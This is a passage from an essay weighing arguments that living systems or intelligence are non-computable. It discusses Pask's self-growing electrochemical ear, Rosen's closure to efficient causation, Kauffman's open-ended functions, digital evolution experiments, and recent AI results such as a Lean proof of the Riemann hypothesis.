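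A fixed program can create only a strictly limited amount of this kind of information on its own. The Kolmogorov complexity of its state after t steps (the length of the shortest program for it) can exceed the length of the original program by only about log₂t bits, because "run this program for t steps" is already a complete description. After a billion steps, the gain is at most about 30 bits plus a constant. Organisms can exceed this limit because random mutations and a changing environment keep adding information, and so can a Turing machine that receives random bits or other outside input.

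Licata thinks intrinsic emergence escapes calculation because of a limit on measurement. A complete description of an organism and its world would require an observer who could detect everything without disturbing anything, and physics allows no such observer. This is a good reason to expect our models of organisms to be incomplete, but it doesn't show that the organisms do anything uncomputable.

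### An ear that nobody designed

Cariani (1995), in *To Grow An Ear*, argues that sensing differs from pure computation, using the example of a 1950s device that built its own sensor. The British cyberneticist Gordon Pask put small platinum electrodes in a dish of acidic ferrous sulphate solution and passed a current through it. Threads of iron grew where most of the current flowed. A thread conducts better than the liquid around it, so it draws more current, while a thread that carries no current dissolves. Because the total current was limited, the threads competed for it.

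The dish had a simple memory. If Pask changed the pattern of currents for a while and then restored it, the threads tended to regrow their old network, and did so faster if that network had been stable longer. When he cut a piece out of a thread, the gap moved from one electrode towards the other until it disappeared.

One night in 1956 or 1957, Pask and his friend Stafford Beer lowered a microphone from a window towards Baker Street in London and let the dish respond to the dawn traffic. They rewarded it with more current, which allowed more growth, but did not specify what it should grow. In further experiments, a network learned to respond to a 50 Hz tone and then to distinguish it from a 100 Hz one. Pask (1960), in *The Natural History of Networks*, reported that training took about half a day and that the network learned to tell two sounds apart more quickly than it learned to detect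 sound at all. The "ear" was a gap in a thread, where fine fibres vibrated with the sound. Other dishes learned to detect magnetism and differences in acidity.

The evidence for all this is thin. Pask gave only a qualitative report, Beer later couldn't remember exactly how they had rewarded the dish, and there is no known independent replication. In a better-documented case from the early 2000s, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an electronic oscillator, but some of their circuits instead picked up and amplified radio signals from nearby computers. Like Thompson's evolved tone detector, these circuits used physical effects that nobody had planned for.

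If Pask's report is accurate, it supports Cariani's distinction. In Wolpert and Korbel's notation, learning usually changes g, the steps of the computation, whereas the dish changed φ, the connection between the computation and the world. The adding machine can't change φ, because rewriting its table would not give it a microphone.

The ear was new relative to a model that described only the currents in the dish. Sound waves had always shaken the liquid, and a simulation that included pressure, vibration and the growth of iron threads could in principle reproduce the ear. The dish shows that a modeller who chooses the variables in advance may leave out one that the system later uses, but it doesn't show that physical systems can't be simulated.

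### Rosen's closed loop

The American theoretical biologist Robert Rosen offered a more formal argument, which he began in 1958 and completed in his book *Life Itself* (1991). In outline, it goes as follows:

1. An organism turns food into other substances with the help of catalysts, chiefly enzymes. The catalysts wear out, so something must keep making them.
2. If the catalyst F makes a product, another catalyst F₁ must make F, another catalyst F₂ must make F₁, and so on.
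3. An organism has only finitely many catalysts, so the chain must close into a loop in which the organism makes them all. Rosen calls this "closure to efficient causation", using Aristotle's term for whatever brings a change about.
4. Turing machines can fully model only what Rosen calls mechanisms, whose descriptions one can assemble from parts specified separately.
5. In a closed loop, nobody can specify any catalyst without the others.
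6. An organism is therefore not a mechanism, and at least one of its models is not computable.

The first three steps are fairly uncontroversial, but the rest are disputed. In *A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life* (2006), Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho concluded that several of Rosen's central notions are ill defined and that his proof is wrong. Rosen's former student Aloisius Louie replied that they had replaced Rosen's definitions with looser ones.

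Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart (2009) took a more direct approach in *A Computable Expression of Closure to Efficient Causation*, writing the closed loop in the lambda calculus. This is Alonzo Church's notation for functions, and it is equivalent in power to Turing machines. A function in the lambda calculus can take other functions, or itself, as input. For any function G, there is an expression f such that f = G(f), so a circular definition can still be valid. Ordinary programs can be circular too. For example, in any general-purpose programming language, one can write a program that prints its own complete text.

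A small example of how such a loop can close uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 6, with each product replaced by its remainder on division by 7.

| Part of the loop | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Metabolism | Multiplies the food, 2, by 3 to make the product, 6 |
| Repair | Multiplies the product by 4, which gives 24 and leaves 3, the number that defines the metabolism |
| Replication | Finds the number for the repair step from the product and the metabolism: only 4 turns 6 into 3 |

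Only the food comes from outside. The metabolism makes the product, the repair step remakes the metabolism, and the product and the metabolism together determine the repair step. This works only because the repair step must be a multiplication. If it could be any rule that assigns one of seven numbers to each of seven products, there would be 7⁷ = 823,543 possible rules, and 117,649 of them would turn 6 into 3. Nothing in the loop would determine which of these to use. The loop therefore works only if far fewer functions are permitted than Rosen supposed.

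This loop is simple enough to check by hand, and a Turing machine could check it too. The loop isn't alive, but it has the form from which Rosen's argument is supposed to follow.

In *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life* (2010), María Luz Cárdenas, Juan-Carlos Letelier and colleagues are more sympathetic to Rosen. They accept that an organism must make its own catalysts, and set out to clarify the conditions under which a system can do so. In the same year, Cárdenas and other colleagues simulated a chemical system with three interlocking cycles that produces all its own catalysts. It maintained itself although the catalysts continually broke down, and it could recover after losing one of them completely, but it died out if it started with too little catalyst.

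Time also makes the loop much less mysterious. The catalysts in a cell at one moment make the catalysts present at the next, so each set depends only on the one before it. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2024), in *Closing the Loop*, add time in this way to a successor of Rosen's model and treat the result as computational. Rosen's argument against Turing machines had left out time, an omission that Licata attributes to the machines themselves.

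### The argument as restated in 2026

Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, trace how biologists arrived at about half a dozen related notions of closure. They define organisational closure as a circular organisation of causes through which living things continuously produce the conditions of their own existence. They call this closure "non-computable", meaning that no step-by-step rule for manipulating symbols fully characterises it. They do not claim that simulating it is impossible.

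Elsewhere in the paper they defend a stronger claim, objecting that the lambda calculus model allows computations that never end. They argue that if every computation must halt, the model runs into the halting problem, because no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary system of this kind will close its loops in finite time.

This objection applies a limit on general methods to single cases. The halting problem shows that no single procedure can determine, for every program, whether it halts. But people can easily prove that particular programs halt, and anyone can confirm that the loop of remainders closes. Turing machines can also model processes that never halt, such as the Game of Life, by calculating the state after any chosen number of steps and then halting. A biologist who wants to know a cell's state an hour from now is asking the same sort of question.

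Rubin and colleagues also usefully distinguish three claims that writers make when they call life non-computable. Only one of them would prevent simulation:

| Claim | Would a simulation have to fail? |
|---|---|
| No algorithm generates the organism's behaviour | Yes |
| No finite list of axioms yields every truth about the organism | No. No such list yields every truth about which programs halt, but computers still run them |
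| Computation does not explain the organism's meaning, autonomy or agency | No. A simulation can predict something without explaining it |

They attribute the first two claims to Rosen and the third to the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. The replies to Rosen seriously weaken the first claim but have little effect on the third.

Rosen's main physical example was protein folding, in which a chain of amino acids takes on the shape that makes it work as an enzyme. Rubin and colleagues follow him in arguing that cells need folded enzymes and that enzymes can't fold outside a living cell's organisation. They dismiss the successes of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, as statistical approximations that depend on large databases of known structures. But in work that won him a Nobel Prize in 1972, Christian Anfinsen unfolded the enzyme ribonuclease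 and found that it refolded and regained its activity with no cell present. Many other proteins need help from the cell to fold, but that help is also chemical. AlphaFold's reliance on data shows that physicists had no fast way to calculate the shapes from first principles, but folding could still follow an algorithm.

### Uses that nobody can list

The American biologist Stuart Kauffman has argued for many years that evolution has no fixed space of possibilities. He developed the argument with the computer scientist Andrea Roli and the biologist Johannes Jaeger (not the Herbert Jaeger of reservoir computing). In *The World Is Not a Theorem* (2021), Kauffman and Roli ask how many uses a screwdriver has. It can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. The argument then proceeds roughly like this:

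1. The uses of a thing depend on what else is around and on what someone is trying to do.
2. One use doesn't follow from another. Nobody could deduce from turning screws that a screwdriver can spear fish.
3. No procedure can therefore list all the uses of a screwdriver.
4. Parts of organisms acquire new uses in the same way. Some early fish had lungs, and in their descendants the lung became a swim bladder, an air-filled sac that controls how high the fish floats. Once swim bladders existed, worms and bacteria could evolve to live in them.
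5. To write equations for a process, a physicist has to state beforehand which variables matter. In evolution the relevant variables include functions, which nobody can list, so no equation or algorithm determines how life evolves.

The third step is plausible, but the fifth doesn't follow. The list of microscopic states can be fixed while the list of functions stays open. For example, a panel with ten switches has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. If a function is any group of states that would do a certain job, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible groups, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, far too many to write out. For a Turing machine's tape, a complete list of groups is impossible even in principle. The possible tapes are countable, but there are uncountably many groups of them, by the same diagonal argument of Cantor's that shows there are more functions than machines. The adding machine's six rules still determine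 its every step, even though nobody can list everything that a tape could be good for.

Fixed rules can surprise the person who wrote them even without exotic physics. In the Game of Life, a pattern of five cells called a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, although the rules include nothing about movement. Enthusiasts later built working computers out of streams of gliders, using a glider for 1 and a gap for 0. Stephen Wolfram calls such cases "computationally irreducible", meaning that there is no faster way to find out what will happen than to work through the steps.

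Kauffman and his colleagues can reply that natural selection acts on functions, not on arbitrary groups of microscopic states. A list of every atom's position doesn't show which arrangements are swim bladders or why they spread. This is right, and it makes theirs a strong argument about explanation. A biologist who wants to know why fish have swim bladders needs concepts missing from a description of the atoms, and may need new ones for every new function. But this argument gives no reason to think that the atoms do anything a Turing machine couldn't calculate.

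### Evolution inside a computer

Experiments in artificial life provide a more direct test, because every rule in them is fixed and known. In 1990 the American ecologist Thomas Ray used a language with only 32 different instructions to write a self-copying program 80 instructions long. He released it into Tierra, a virtual computer that made occasional copying errors. Before long, programs of 45 instructions appeared that had lost the ability to copy themselves and used their neighbours' copying instructions instead. Hosts then evolved resistance to these parasites, and some began to exploit them. Ray had not specified parasitism in advance. The hosts' copying instructions had acquired a new use, much as the lung did.

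In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003), Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues used a similar system, Avida, to study how a difficult function arises. They rewarded programs for performing nine logical operations. The hardest, EQU, checks whether two digits match, and it evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When they rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50. EQU had built on the simpler operations, but the experimenters had chosen all nine goals.

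In *Computational Life*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2024) also removed the goals. They started with about 131,000 strings of 64 random bytes, none of which could copy itself. Pairs of strings joined at random, ran as a single program that could overwrite its own text, and separated again. In about 40% of runs, self-copying programs appeared and took over, so fixed rules had produced a new function without a designer or a reward.

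None of these systems has kept producing new kinds of function for nearly as long as life on Earth has. They typically have a burst of novelty and then settle into variations on what they have already found. *Digital Red Queen* (2026), by Akarsh Kumar and colleagues, used a language model to write programs that fight for control of a virtual computer, each designed to beat all its predecessors. The programs became better at beating opponents they had never faced, but separate runs also grew more alike in behaviour, moving towards one general strategy.

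Researchers disagree about what simulations lack that open-ended evolution needs. López-Díaz and Gershenson point to semantic closure, in which symbols such as those in DNA help to build the machinery that interprets them. Rubin and colleagues report numerical work by Marco Faggian from 2025 in which catalytic closure (a chemical network that makes its own catalysts) seemed to drive diversification. Size may matter too, since each simulated world is tiny compared with an ocean. These proposals are models that run on computers, so if any of them succeeded, it would count against the view that open-ended evolution lies beyond Turing machines. The failures so far leave the question open, because a short run in a small world can't show what a longer run in a larger one would do.

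### Models that nobody can obtain

Even if a process is computable, it may be impossible to obtain the right model of it. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) base their case against artificial general intelligence on this point. They say they don't regard the dynamics of complex systems as uncomputable once known, but they claim that scientists can't obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions. A complete physical model of a brain would need the initial quantum state of about 10²⁶ particles, together with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information.

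Landgrebe and Smith add that organisms and their environments are non-ergodic, meaning that what happens along one history can differ from the average over all possible histories. They illustrate this with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal chances. The average factor is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group grows by 5% a round. But a typical player has about as many wins as losses, and a win followed by a loss multiplies the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. If everyone starts with £100, the expected wealth after 100 rounds is about £13,150, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 pence. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that a machine trained on past data is not guaranteed to do well when the future differs from the past.

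The gamble is non-ergodic and takes three lines of code to simulate, so non-ergodic behaviour doesn't by itself prevent modelling. Landgrebe and Smith accept this, but say the example is too simple to represent real complex systems. Their more general point about obtaining models is sound for anyone who hopes to copy a particular brain atom by atom. But it doesn't support Licata's alternative, because a model made of continuous equations needs parameters and starting conditions just as much as a Turing machine does.

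It is also unclear why a machine would need such a model to act intelligently. Landgrebe and Smith say that human brains respond well to non-ergodic situations without any preparation, and brains evidently do this without a complete mathematical model of the world or of themselves. Since Landgrebe and Smith regard the brain as a purely material system, they would need a further argument to show that no artificial system could do the same.

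### What these arguments imply for AI

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* that algorithms can't recognise new opportunities as organisms do, and so can't achieve general intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to fail on text sequences absent from their training material. They also point out that OpenAI stopped reporting a standard programming test, SWE-bench Verified, after finding flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited. They concede that a bad test doesn't show that machines lack the ability it was meant to measure.

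Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The release came six weeks after their paper, which is dated October 9, 2026. Alpöge found the proof with the company's model Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No training material contained the proof, and a computer checked every step against the rules of formal logic, so it is a case of fixed rules producing something new.

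Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could reply that mathematics is a closed formal world, without objects like screwdrivers that can be put to new uses. ARC-AGI-3, which tests AI systems in unfamiliar game-like environments, is closer to their concern. In March, when the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve all its environments and the leading models scored below 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). These environments are far simpler than a forest or a workshop, but the result counts against the view that algorithms can't cope with unfamiliar situations at all.

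Rubin and colleagues make a narrower claim, which these results don't affect. They acknowledge that language models now use tools, keep memories and adapt during a conversation, but argue that people still set the models' objectives and supply their hardware and electricity, and that, unlike a bacterium, the models don't produce the conditions of their own existence. That is true of every AI system in use in late 2026. This is a difference in autonomy, and a system without that autonomy can evidently still prove a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years.
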